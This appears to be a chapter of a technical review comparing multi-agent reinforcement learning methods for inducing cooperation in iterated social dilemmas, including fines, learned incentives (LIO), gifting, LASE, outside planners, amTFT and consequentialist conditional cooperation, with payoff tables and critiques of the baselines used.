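In the IPD, each player chooses from the set $A=\{C,D\}$. If players may also fine each other, each choice gains a second part, and the set becomes

$$A'=\{C,D\}\times\{\text{fine},\ \text{no fine}\}.$$

Payments work the same way. Let $p^{ij}$ be the amount that player $i$ adds to player $j$'s reward, positive for a payment and negative for a fine, and let $c$ be what each unit costs the player who imposes it. Player $j$'s reward then changes from $r^j$ to

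$$\tilde r^j=r^j+\sum_{i\neq j}p^{ij}-c\sum_{i\neq j}|p^{ji}|.$$

Under the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, a fine of 1.5 for each defection turns the usual gain of 1 from defecting into a loss of 0.5:

| Own move / other's move | Reward without fines | Reward when the other player fines defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | -1 | -1 |
| Defect / cooperate | 0 | -1.5 |
| Cooperate / defect | -3 | -3 |
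| Defect / defect | -2 | -3.5 |

Cooperating is now the better move in every round, so a naive learner finds this move by following its own gradient, without needing to reciprocate or remember the previous round.

A player still has to choose to impose the fine, though. Suppose that each fine lowers the punisher's reward by 0.5. If the game ends after this round, a selfish agent won't fine a player who has defected, because it would lose 0.5 and gain nothing. Fining increases the punisher's total reward only if the opponent changes its behaviour afterwards. The punisher gains 2 points each time the opponent cooperates instead of defecting, so 25 rounds of cooperation make up for the 50 points lost by imposing 100 fines. An agent that considers only the current match may never discover this, because the opponent learns between matches.

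If an agent that can fine induces more cooperation than one that can't, the fines alone may explain the difference. A simple control is an agent that follows a fixed rule of fining every defection. If opponents cooperate just as much with that agent, learning when to fine didn't increase cooperation.

### Fines that pay the punisher

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) removes the disincentive to punish by giving the punisher whatever the fined player loses, so $c$ is -1. Each player chooses a move and also names a move to penalise in the other player (cooperation, defection or neither), so each has six possible actions. The fine applies only if the other player made the named move.

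Their prisoner's dilemma gives each player 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets -0.5. A player therefore gains 0.5 by defecting, and the fine that worked best was 2. Independent Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action from experience, played the game for 4,000 rounds. Some of the 100 runs ended in mutual defection without fines, but with fines the learners cooperated consistently after about 500 rounds. Fines also helped in Chicken, but in Stag Hunt the learners did nearly as well as possible without them.

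Schmid and colleagues then tried a public goods game with 32, 64 and 128 players, who met in random pairs to fine each other. More than 90% cooperated when fines were available, compared with a small and unstable share when they weren't.

This result is surprising because the fines don't make mutual cooperation stable. Suppose both players cooperate and penalise defection, so that each earns 1. Either one can switch to penalising cooperation, which raises its own reward to 3 and cuts the other's to -1. The other player then does better by defecting, and the switching continues. In the game's only equilibrium, each player cooperates half the time and earns 0.5 on average, so the learners did much better than the equilibrium predicts. Schmid and colleagues suggest that this may be because the learners explored less and less over time. Anyone who uses a different learner should check that cooperation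 still emerges.

A few agents found the loophole. Of 64 players, about 50 cooperated and penalised defection, about 10 cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation.

The size of the fine needs checking too. Under the printed formula, a player in the public goods game gains less than 1 point by defecting, yet the fines range from 20 to 300. The formula also gives 64 cooperators a combined 64 points per round, while the plotted totals are in the thousands. The experiments probably used payoffs multiplied by the number of players. A defector among 64 players would then gain 62 points, and the fines of 50, 100 and 160 would be reasonable. A researcher who combined those fines with the printed payoffs would make the game far more coercive.

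The only baseline is the same Q-learner without fines. It isolates the effect of fines well, since nothing else changes. However, it is a weak baseline because the learners in the two-player games receive no information about the previous round and so can't represent tit-for-tat. The experiments show that fines help learners that can't reciprocate, but they don't compare fines with LOLA or any other shaper.

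### How LIO learns what to pay

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LIO, a method in which agents give each other rewards instead of penalties. Each agent has an ordinary policy for playing the game and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them. Recipients add these rewards to their game rewards and learn from the total.

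The incentive function can't learn from the same episode in which it pays, because a payment has no effect until the recipient has updated its policy. LIO therefore waits. The agents play an episode, and each recipient $j$ moves its policy parameters from $\theta^j$ to $\hat\theta^j$. They then play a second episode with the new policies, and giver $i$ adjusts the parameters $\eta^i$ of its incentive function along

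$$\nabla_{\eta^i}J^i=\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i,$$

where $J^i$ is the giver's return from the game in the second episode. The first factor measures how a change in the payments would have changed what the recipient learned. The second measures how much the giver gains from such a change in the recipient's policy. LOLA multiplies similar quantities, but it predicts the opponent's step before the opponent has taken it.

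In the IPD, suppose the giver rewards the recipient with $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting. Cooperating lowers the recipient's own payoff by 1, so its gradient favours cooperation when $\eta_C-\eta_D>1$. If the recipient's probability of cooperating rises by $p$, the giver's expected payoff rises by $2p$ per round. The giver's gradient updates therefore keep raising $\eta_C$ and lowering $\eta_D$ until cooperating is the recipient's better move. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a version of the IPD without memory.

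That argument leaves out what an agent loses by giving rewards. LIO subtracts the total reward given, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, from the incentive function's objective, not from the giver's reward in the game. This weight was 1 in one of the three test games, 0.0001 in another and 0 in the IPD, so in the IPD an agent could give up to 3 points per round without losing anything.

The standard version of LIO also needs access to the recipients' policies and differentiates through their updates. A decentralised version estimates each recipient's policy from its actions, but still needs that recipient's observations and rewards. If LIO outperforms an agent that has no reward channel, the difference could therefore come from the channel or from the extra information.

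### Giving the baselines the same actions

Yang and colleagues gave the baselines reward-giving actions too. Some ordinary policy-gradient learners could choose whether to give a fixed reward (2, 1.5 or 1.1), while others could give any amount up to a cap. LOLA had the same two kinds of action. They also included an ordinary learner that could not give rewards.

They tested these agents in the Escape Room, a small game in which a player gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if enough other players pull a lever. Players lose 1 point for moving when too few players are at the lever, and those who pull it don't get the 10 points. The best total is 9 points with two players, one of whom must pull the lever, and 8 with three players, two of whom must pull it.

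LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs. Ordinary learners that couldn't give rewards ended with negative totals. Adding reward-giving actions helped ordinary learners and LOLA in some runs but not others. Since these baselines could also give rewards, that ability alone can't explain LIO's lead. An ordinary learner judges an action by what follows in the same episode, and the benefit of giving a reward usually comes later.

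In a further test, a single agent had to persuade an ordinary learner to pull the lever. LOLA succeeded in 2 of 20 runs, while LIO quickly reached nearly the best total reward. A simpler baseline kept its own policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes and then updated on the result. It improved steadily, though much more slowly than LIO. This is a good baseline for testing incentive methods, because its updates reflect the delayed effect of the rewards it gives without differentiating through the recipient's learning.

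The comparison was less even in what agents lost by giving rewards. A baseline that gave away 2 points lost 2 points from the reward it was learning to maximise, while LIO's policy lost nothing and its incentive function lost $\alpha$ points for each point given. In the Escape Room $\alpha$ was 1, so the difference was modest. In the third game, Cleanup, where apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river, $\alpha$ was 0.0001. The LIO agents split the work, with one cleaning and the other collecting apples and rewarding the cleaner. They earned far more than the baselines, but they lost almost nothing by giving, which may account for part of the gap.

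The Cleanup result has another problem. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary actor-critic learners fell short of the best total in the small version of the game. *D3C* (2020), a paper on agents that learn to share one another's losses, reports that such a learner (A2C) reached it in the same version, with default settings and no tuning. If ordinary learners already do that well, an incentive channel has nothing to improve, and the game can't separate good methods from bad ones. LIO was impractical to run in the *D3C* code because each agent needs every other agent's policy, so this evidence comes from comparing plots across two papers. It is still a good reason to run a well-tuned ordinary learner on Cleanup before anything else.

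### What the reviewers asked for

The published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* show how hard it can be to get a missing baseline added. One reviewer found the experiments sound but wanted a comparison with more methods, such as Social Influence, which rewards an agent for affecting what others do. The reviewer also asked for games with more than three agents.

The researchers replied that Social Influence had no public code, and they argued from earlier scores instead of running it. In the original Cleanup, Social Influence had scored about 200, and inequity aversion, a method that makes agents dislike unequal rewards, had scored about 250. LIO beat inequity aversion in the researchers' own experiments, so they reasoned that it should also compare well with Social Influence. The weak point is that the earlier scores come from five agents on a large map,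 while LIO's win came from two agents on a small map with fewer actions. Rankings can change between games that different, as they did for SHAPER and the Good Shepherd.

The reviewer then raised the score, citing "additional experiments with the Social Influence paper and with more agents". The reply included a new five-player Escape Room experiment, in which LIO reached the best total of 17, but no experiment with Social Influence, which is also missing from the published list of Cleanup baselines. A favourable review is therefore not proof that a comparison exists, and readers can check by looking for its scores.

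Another reviewer asked how the results change with $\alpha$, which sets the penalty for giving rewards. The reply agreed that varying $\alpha$ would be informative but gave no results. The method is sensitive to $\alpha$. If it is too high, agents stop giving rewards before any of them has learned what the rewards do, and if it is zero, nothing discourages them from giving rewards wastefully. A researcher who runs LIO as a baseline should try several values of $\alpha$, as with the look-ahead step in LOLA, and report the rewards given at each one.

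### Gifts that come out of the giver's reward

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) introduced gifting as an ordinary action and found that it could greatly improve learning in a resource-sharing game. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains, so $c$ is 1 and the group's total reward stays the same.

Zero-sum gifts change a game much less than fines do. In a single round, an unconditional gift only lowers the giver's reward, so selfish players have no reason to give one and gifting creates no new stable outcome. Gifting has its effect during learning, which *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) describes in Stag Hunt. In this game, hunting together gives the highest reward, but hunting alone carries a severe penalty. Without gifting, agents often settle for foraging. If they can give gifts, they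 do so early in training, which makes hunting less risky, and then learn to hunt together.

That result doesn't carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. Once both players in Stag Hunt are hunting stag, neither gains by switching, so the gifts only need to get them to that point. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can gain by defecting even when both are cooperating. A gifting result from Stag Hunt is therefore not a suitable comparison for a new agent tested on the IPD.

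LASE, the method of Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, makes the gifts depend on the recipient's behaviour. Agent $i$ gives agent $j$ a fraction $w^{ij}$ of its reward and keeps the rest, so each agent ends up with

$$r^{i,\text{tot}}=\sum_j w^{ji}r^j.$$

LASE sets the fraction by estimating how much better $j$'s actual move was for $i$ than the moves $i$ expected $j$ to make. The gift is larger when the move was better than expected, and $i$ gives nothing when the move was harmful.

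Two LASE agents learned to cooperate in about 93% of rounds in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD). LOLA also earned a high total reward, although it learned more slowly and less steadily. But Kong and colleagues used a mild version of the dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 0.2 and raises the other's by 1.2. If both players gave each other a fixed fraction of their rewards, cooperating would be worthwhile once that fraction exceeded one-seventh. With the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used, where cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2, the fraction would have to exceed one-third.

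Using LASE with those older payoffs creates another problem, because they are all zero or negative. The giver shares a fraction of its own reward, which is usually a loss, so an agent that tried to reward its partner for cooperating would punish it. Adding a constant to every payoff fixes this without changing the game when there are no gifts, but the constant affects the size of the gifts, so the paper should report it.

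### LIO and LOLA in the same study

Kong and colleagues list both LIO and LOLA among their baselines, but their discussion of the results does not directly rank shaping other agents through moves in the game against shaping them by giving them rewards. It covers LOLA only in the IPD and LIO only in four grid games: the Coin Game, Cleanup, and grid versions of Stag Hunt and the snowdrift game, in which everyone benefits when somebody clears the snow.

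LIO did poorly in all four grid games, while LASE did well. LIO had near-best totals in Yang and colleagues' version of Cleanup, but the new version has four agents and no cleaning beam, so an agent has to walk to the waste to clear it. Kong and colleagues note that LIO needs the scale of the rewards its agents give to be set by hand for each game. Their result is evidence that LIO doesn't transfer easily to new games. To show that LASE is the better method, they would also have to show that they had tuned LIO's reward scale and cost weight for each game.

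They also object to LIO on principle, because its payments don't come out of the giver's reward and so alter the original game. Schmid and colleagues make a similar point. The objection is fair, but zero-sum gifts alter the game too. They preserve the group's total reward but change what each player gains from each move, and the game is a dilemma because of those individual gains.

The most relevant experiment for inducing cooperation put one LASE agent in Cleanup with three ordinary A2C learners. Four A2C agents together earned almost nothing. With LASE present, one of the ordinary learners took up cleaning, and the group earned about as much as it did with an agent trained to maximise everyone's reward, which did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. LASE therefore changed another learner's behaviour, as a claim of inducing cooperation requires. Repeating the experiment with LOLA-style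 and other channel-free shapers in LASE's place would test whether the gifts were necessary.

### An outside planner as a ceiling

The channel doesn't have to belong to a player. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, add a planning agent that watches two learners and gives them extra rewards or punishments. The planner wants the highest total reward for the players. It considers their next learning step, much as LOLA does, and changes its own parameters in the direction

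$$\sum_i \eta_i\big(\nabla_p\nabla_i V_i^{p}\big)^{\top}\nabla_i V,$$

where $\nabla_p$ and $\nabla_i$ are gradients over the planner's and player $i$'s parameters, $\eta_i$ is the player's step size, $V_i^p$ is the value of the planner's incentives to that player, and $V$ is the players' total return from the original game.

In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting earned a player 1 point more than cooperating, and the planner could add or remove up to 3 points. The learners defected without the planner and cooperated with it. The planner rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common. Because it didn't have to punish anyone when nobody defected, the incentives it had to give out shrank towards zero.

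Baumann and colleagues also tried a version in which the planner could only move rewards between the players. Under their payoffs, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Moving slightly more than 1 point from a lone defector to a lone cooperator is enough to make cooperating better whatever the other player does, because the defector then gets less than 3 and the cooperator more than 1. No points move when both players make the same choice.

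A planner works better as a ceiling than as a rival for a self-interested shaper, because it has no reward of its own in the game and already aims to raise the group's total reward. Its result estimates how well learners that remain selfish can do when given incentives. A shaper that gets close to this result has little to gain from an added channel for rewarding or penalizing other agents.

### Whether to include these methods at all

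Zhou and colleagues left LIO and learned penalties out of the Reciprocator's comparison because these methods add actions. There is a good case for this, since it keeps the IPD unchanged and every score refers to the same dilemma. The added actions can also give an agent privileged access to its opponent's learning. A firm can offer a competitor money, but it can't make the competitor's learning algorithm count the offer as success. LIO assumes that recipients can't reject a reward, and Kong and colleagues leave the refusal of gifts to future work. In a real deployment, a wary opponent may learn early on to refuse them.

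The case for including methods that add reward or penalty actions depends on the game. In the IPD and the Coin Game, each player's ordinary moves affect the other's reward, so an agent can reward and punish without added actions. In the Escape Room test with one designated lever-puller, that player loses by pulling the lever, and nothing the other player does in the game can compensate for the loss. LOLA without added actions could not induce the player to pull the lever, however well it predicted that player's learning. If the intended application resembles this game, a comparison without added actions would leave out the only methods that could work.

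Even in the IPD, leaving these methods out hides how much the restriction hurts performance. A designer who could add payments to a real system would want to know whether a sophisticated shaper does any better than a naive learner with a simple bonus for cooperating. I would therefore leave these methods out of the main ranking but still run at least one of them.

### Three fair designs

One option is to give the reward and penalty actions to every agent, including the proposed one. The deduction for using them, the cap and the right to refuse should then be the same for all agents, which goes further than Yang and colleagues did. The comparison also needs an agent that gives rewards or penalties by a fixed rule. This design tests which method uses incentives best, but it may disadvantage a method built for the smaller action set, so each method needs its own tuning in the enlarged game.

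Another design removes the channel for rewards and penalties from every agent. Without payments, LIO is an ordinary policy-gradient learner, and without fines, the agents of Schmid and colleagues are ordinary Q-learners, so in practice this design excludes the whole family of methods from the comparison. It suits a claim about influencing others through the game's own moves, provided the claim is explicitly limited to those moves.

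The remaining option is to let each method keep its own actions and report the incentive methods in a separate table, with payments counted. The counting matters a great deal. When Yang and colleagues paired LIO with an ordinary learner in the IPD, LIO learned to defect while paying its partner to cooperate. In the game itself, that outcome gives LIO 0 and its partner -3. The partner needs at least 1 point per round to make cooperating worthwhile, and the cap was 3:

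| | LIO agent | Ordinary learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0 | -3 | -3 |
| After a payment of 1 per round | -1 | -2 | -3 |
| After a payment of 3 per round | -3 | 0 | -3 |

On game reward alone, LIO looks like a better exploiter than M-FOS, which earned -0.51 against a naive learner. If LIO had to fund a payment of 1, it would earn only as much as under mutual cooperation, and at the cap it would earn less than under mutual defection. The two agents' combined reward is -3 in every row, compared with -2 when both cooperate, so the payments shift the loss between the agents but don't remove it.

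The separate table should also report what happens after the channel closes. Baumann and colleagues switched their planner off partway through and found that cooperation lasted in some games but needed continued intervention in others. The same test would show whether an agent's rewards had taught its opponents to reciprocate or only kept them cooperating while the rewards continued.

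## Comparing with amTFT and other methods that start from known policies

Some agents use only the game's own actions but start with ready-made policies for cooperating and defecting, so they only have to decide when to use each. The best-known example is approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), by Lerer and Peysakhovich.

### How amTFT works

Before the game, amTFT trains two sets of policies by self-play. In one run, each player receives the sum of both players' rewards and learns a cooperative policy, $\pi^C$. In the other, each player receives only its own reward and learns a selfish policy, $\pi^D$. Training on the summed reward is easier because it amounts to one learner controlling both players, whereas selfish learners may never settle on a policy.

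During the game, amTFT switches between these policies:

1. It starts with $\pi^C$ and watches what its partner does.
2. If the partner's action differs from what the cooperative policy would have chosen, amTFT simulates many copies of the game from the current position. In half of them the partner takes its actual action, and in the other half it takes the cooperative one. Both players then follow the cooperative policies. The difference between the partner's average totals is its gain from deviating, called the debit.
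3. amTFT adds each debit to a running total, $W$, and keeps cooperating while $W$ is below a threshold, $T$.
4. Once $W$ passes $T$, amTFT runs more simulations to find a number of steps, $k$, such that $k$ steps of mutual defection would cost the partner more than $\alpha W$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. It plays $\pi^D$ for $k$ steps, resets $W$ to zero and returns to cooperating.

A higher $T$ makes amTFT more tolerant of errors in its estimates, but also lets the partner gain more without punishment. A higher $\alpha$ makes cheating less profitable and mistaken punishments more harmful.

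### One pass through the IPD

Take the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, with $T$ and $\alpha$ both at 1.5 and no discounting. A partner that defects against a cooperator gets 0 instead of -1, so each deviation adds 1 to the debit:

| Round | Partner | amTFT | Debit afterwards | Partner's reward | amTFT's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 0 | -3 |
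| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 2, above the threshold | 0 | -3 |
| 4 to 7 | Defects | Defects | Reset to 0 | -2 a round | -2 a round |
| 8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0 | -1 | -1 |

The punishment has to reduce the partner's payoff by more than $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. Each round of mutual defection gives the partner 1 less than mutual cooperation would, so the shortest sufficient punishment is four rounds. Over rounds 2 to 7 the partner earns -8, compared with -6 if it had cooperated throughout, so cheating leaves it worse off. But amTFT earns -14 over the same rounds, so enforcing cooperation greatly reduces its own payoff.

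amTFT does especially poorly against a partner that never cooperates, because it returns to cooperation after $k$ rounds whatever the partner has done. Tit-for-tat keeps defecting until its partner cooperates. With these settings, a permanent defector exploits amTFT in two rounds out of every six, so amTFT averages -2.33 per round, while tit-for-tat averages -2 in the long run. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising $\alpha$ after each punishment to limit this loss.

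They also prove a guarantee for an idealised amTFT that has exact values and punishes every profitable deviation. Let $d^*$ be the most that a partner can gain from one deviation and $\delta$ the discount factor. If permanent mutual defection would reduce the partner's return by more than $d^*/\delta$, the partner can't do better than cooperate whenever amTFT is cooperating. In the IPD this condition becomes $1/(1-\delta) > 1/\delta$, which holds for any $\delta$ above 0.5.

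The amTFT paper contains two slips that could mislead anyone reimplementing the method. The inequality that defines $k$ has its sign reversed compared with the proof. The pseudocode also computes $k$ from $\alpha W$ in one line and from $\alpha T$ in the next. With $\alpha$ at 1.1, the partner in the example would face three rounds of punishment under $\alpha W$ but only two under $\alpha T$, and two rounds would only cancel its gain.

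### Tournament results

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in the Coin Game and in a version of Atari Pong in which scoring a point earns 1 and costs the other player 2. Cooperating in Pong means hitting the ball gently back and forth so that nobody scores. If $S_1(X,Y)$ is the average reward of strategy $X$ against strategy $Y$, and $S_2(X,Y)$ is what $Y$ earns in that match, their three measures are

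$$\text{SelfMatch}(X)=S_1(X,X),$$
$$\text{Safety}(X)=S_1(X,D)-S_1(D,D),$$
$$\text{IncentC}(X)=S_2(X,C)-S_2(X,D).$$

SelfMatch shows how well two copies do together. Safety compares $X$ with a defector when both face a defector, so a very negative value means that $X$ is easy to exploit. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with $X$ than by defecting. In the Coin Game, the results were as follows:

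| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | -58 | -41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | -58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | -59 |
| amTFT | 63 | -16 | 33 |

amTFT is the only strategy here that makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner, which earned 65 by cooperating with it and 32 by defecting. Grim is a useful control because it has the same two policies as amTFT and differs only in how it switches. It defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner takes any action that its own cooperative policy wouldn't have chosen. Two separately trained cooperators may take different routes to the same coin, which is enough to set Grim off. amTFT tolerates the detour because the partner has gained nothing by it. The 61-point gap between Grim and amTFT therefore comes from the switching rule, not from the head start that they share.

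The evidence from Pong is weaker. The summary gives amTFT a Safety of -1 and an IncentC of 2.5, but the full table of matches in the appendix implies about -4 and 0. In that table, a partner lost about 4 points against amTFT whether it cooperated or defected. Even so, amTFT was much harder to exploit than a pure cooperator, whose Safety was about -18.

### A partner that learns

A fixed defector is only one possible exploiter, and a learner might find a better way to cheat. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore trained a new selfish learner in the Coin Game against each of three fixed teachers. The learner learned to exploit a pure cooperator. It also learned to grab every coin against a pure defector, although slowly, because the defector usually reached the coins first. It learned to cooperate with amTFT, and both players earned higher rewards than when the teacher was a pure defector.

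This is good evidence that amTFT can induce cooperation in a learner, since the other two teachers used the same policies that amTFT switches between. But the task was easier than shaping during simultaneous learning, because amTFT's rule for responding never changed and the naive learner therefore correctly assumed a fixed environment. The result also comes from only one game. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the experiment in Pong, but found their training algorithm too unstable.

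### What amTFT has to know beforehand

amTFT needs both players' rewards, first to train the cooperative policy and then to calculate what the partner gains from each deviation. It also has to see the partner's actions. These requirements rule it out as an equal rival for an agent that observes only its own reward.

amTFT also has to control both players during training, though it doesn't need access to the opponent it will eventually meet. During the game, it needs a simulator that can start from the current position. If it runs $B$ copies of each of the two alternatives for $M$ steps, every unexpected action requires $2BM$ simulated steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried replacing the simulations with a learned estimate of the partner's future reward. This version maintained cooperation in the Coin Game, though less efficiently, and required extra training on positions that cooperative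 players never reach.

Finally, someone has to choose what counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich choose the highest total reward. This is uncontroversial in the IPD and the Coin Game because the players' positions are symmetric and there is one obvious way to cooperate. They acknowledge that other games may need a different target.

### Choosing among cooperative outcomes

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show how much can depend on this choice. One of their games has two players who each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, both get 0. Both matching outcomes are better for everyone than a mismatch, and neither player would leave one alone. The right one depends on the standard:

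| Standard | What it recommends | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Both play B | 4 and 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Both play S | 2 and 2 |
| Highest product of rewards | Toss a shared coin between the two | 3 and 1.5 on average |

Suppose one amTFT agent was trained to maximize the total payoff and the other to maximize the worse-off player's payoff. One plays B, the other plays S, and both earn 0 in every round. Each deviates from what the other considers cooperative, but neither gains by it, so the debit never reaches the threshold and neither agent punishes the other. They can continue like this indefinitely.

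In a more complex coin game, the same kind of disagreement does lead to punishment. The two players can collect a shared coin together, which maximises their total reward but favours one of them. An inequality-averse agent will sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a coin of its own. Stastny and colleagues found that an amTFT agent trained to maximise total reward classified some of these compensating moves as defection and punished them.

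They then compared agents from separate training runs. In the IPD and the original Coin Game, these agents usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, performance fell slightly when both agents had trained for the same standard and sharply when they had trained for different ones.

Choosing "the cooperative policy" therefore gives the agent a skill and also settles in advance how the players will divide the gains. Training both amTFT agents for the same standard removes a disagreement that independently designed agents would have to resolve. Methods without an explicit target have the same problem. When Stastny and colleagues ran LOLA in the B-or-S game, different training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other.

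Their remedy is to give amTFT several acceptable standards. If an unexpected move fits another standard on its list, the agent picks a new standard at random from the list instead of punishing. This greatly improved coordination when the two agents' lists overlapped. However, a flexible agent is easier to exploit because it ends up accepting whatever an inflexible partner insists on. A comparison that uses amTFT in an asymmetric game should name the standard and report each player's reward, because the total alone would favour an agent trained to maximise it.

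### Switching on results instead of actions

amTFT can't calculate a debit if it can't see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, keep the two trained policies but base the switch on the agent's own reward. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above

$$(1-\lambda)\rho_{CC}+\lambda\rho_{CD},$$

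where $\rho_{CC}$ is what it would average if both players cooperated, $\rho_{CD}$ is what it would average by cooperating with a defector, and $\lambda$ sets its leniency.

In the IPD, $\rho_{CC}$ is -1 and $\rho_{CD}$ is -3, so with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the threshold is -1.2. Each defection lowers the agent's payoff by 2 points, so a partner can defect in just under 10% of rounds without triggering punishment, and would then average about -0.9. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the partner defect less often, but makes the agent more likely to mistake bad luck for defection.

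Consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) worked in a fishing game where the players couldn't see each other, and about as well as amTFT in Pong. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made the Pong penalty uncertain. Conceding a point now cost 20 points with a probability of 10%, so the average cost was still 2:

| Game and strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, CCC | 0 | -4.6 | 3.3 |
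| Pong, amTFT | -1.6 | -5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, CCC | -0.2 | -12.2 | -5.7 |
| Risky Pong, amTFT | -3.6 | -3.1 | 2.5 |

In risky Pong, a defector can score several times before the CCC agent loses any points, and 1,000 steps were too few for the average to reveal the cheating. amTFT judges each action by its expected effect, so it responded much sooner. (Its Safety in ordinary Pong, -5.2, is also closer to the -4 implied by the original match table than to the -1 in the original summary.)

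CCC is the better baseline for a new agent that can't observe its opponent's actions or rewards during play. But CCC is easy to beat in a short game with rare, large losses, so a researcher should also try amTFT there if the agents can observe enough to use it.

### Trained detectors of defection

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, train a neural network to recognise how cooperative a partner is from recent play. They also mix the cooperative and defecting policies in different proportions, so their agent can vary how much it cooperates. The agent plays a policy slightly more cooperative than its estimate of the partner's.

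In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) considers gradual responses an improvement over switching between full cooperation and full defection, because a partner may be willing to cooperate only partly. He proposes a gradual tit-for-tat based on estimated rewards but leaves the experiments to future work.

In two grid games, pairs of Wang and colleagues' agents reached full cooperation even when both started by defecting. Against a partner that alternated between fixed policies, the agent earned more than a pure cooperator would have, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had been a pure defector. Detection became less accurate when the partner switched quickly.

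These results provide little evidence about inducing cooperation in a learner. The partner changed its policy on a schedule, so nothing the agent did could make it more cooperative. A selfish player would always defect against such a partner. The network had also learned to recognise cooperation from examples of two trained policies, and a learner's early, clumsy play may resemble neither. Before using this method as a baseline against learners, a researcher should check that the network recognises cooperation in recordings of learners at several stages of training.

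### Whether to include amTFT

The case for excluding amTFT is strongest when a paper claims that its agent shapes others during simultaneous learning. amTFT's policies and switching rule stay fixed during the game. Selfish learners in the Coin Game have to learn to cooperate from their own rewards, which is the hardest part of the problem, but amTFT avoids this by training both players on their joint reward before the game. Zhou and colleagues borrow amTFT's debit idea for the Reciprocator, but their agent starts without a cooperative policy, so losing to amTFT early in a run would mostly reflect that difference.

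On the other hand, the policies are often easy to obtain. In the IPD they are "always cooperate" and "always defect", and a researcher can write tit-for-tat by hand. When a naive learner plays against fixed tit-for-tat, its updates favour cooperation from the start. If a new method needs a long training run or access to the opponent's parameters and still does no better than fixed tit-for-tat, those extra requirements are not yet justified.

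Even in larger games, a good experiment may already include both policies that amTFT needs, because the usual ceiling is a pair trained on joint reward and the usual control is a pair of selfish learners. Adding amTFT then requires only the switching rule and a simulator. Lerer and Peysakhovich list 40,000 training games for the Coin Game, with an average of 500 steps per game. If each of the two training runs was that long, amTFT trained for about 40 million steps, which is modest compared with the training of the shapers discussed earlier.

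amTFT's head start is therefore more a reason to label its results clearly than to leave it out. amTFT has three fair uses.

Testing a new agent against a fixed amTFT opponent shows whether the agent responds to a partner that rewards cooperation. In the original Coin Game, a score near 65 would mean that the agent had learned to cooperate, and a score near 32 would mean that it was defecting and losing reward as a result. A score well above 65 would probably mean that it had found a way to cheat. If the new agent does cooperate, it is amTFT that induced the cooperation.

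A pair of amTFT agents is a more realistic upper bound than a pair trained on joint reward, because each amTFT agent can defend itself against a selfish partner. A new agent that reaches amTFT's 63 points in the original Coin Game can gain little more from better reciprocity.

When amTFT is the baseline, it should replace the new agent against the same learners, and its training games and simulated steps should be reported beside its score. If the new agent matches amTFT over the whole run without starting from a known policy, that is strong evidence for the new method. If it falls behind, a second run in which it also starts from amTFT's cooperative policy would show how much the starting policy mattered.

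## Comparing with agents whose own reward is changed

amTFT starts with a cooperative policy that somebody trained beforehand. Designers can also make an agent cooperate by changing the reward it learns from. Agent $i$ earns $r^i$ in the game but trains on $r^i+b^i$, where $b^i$ is a bonus or penalty that only this agent's learning algorithm receives. The other players' rewards stay as they were, which is the difference from payments and fines.

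### Training on the group's reward

The simplest bonus is everyone else's reward, so that the agent trains on the group's total:

$$\tilde r^i=r^i+\sum_{j\neq i}r^j.$$

In the IPD with the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, each act of cooperation raises the total by 1 whatever the other player does, so the agent learns to cooperate unconditionally. Once learning has settled, the rewards per round in the original game are:

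| Pair | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish learners | -2 | -2 | -4 |
| One group-reward agent, one selfish learner | -3 | 0 | -3 |
| Two group-reward agents | -1 | -1 | -2 |

The group's total improves with each agent whose reward is changed, but no agent has influenced another. In the middle row, the selfish learner defects in every round, just as it did against another selfish learner. A paper that reported only the total could present that row as progress.

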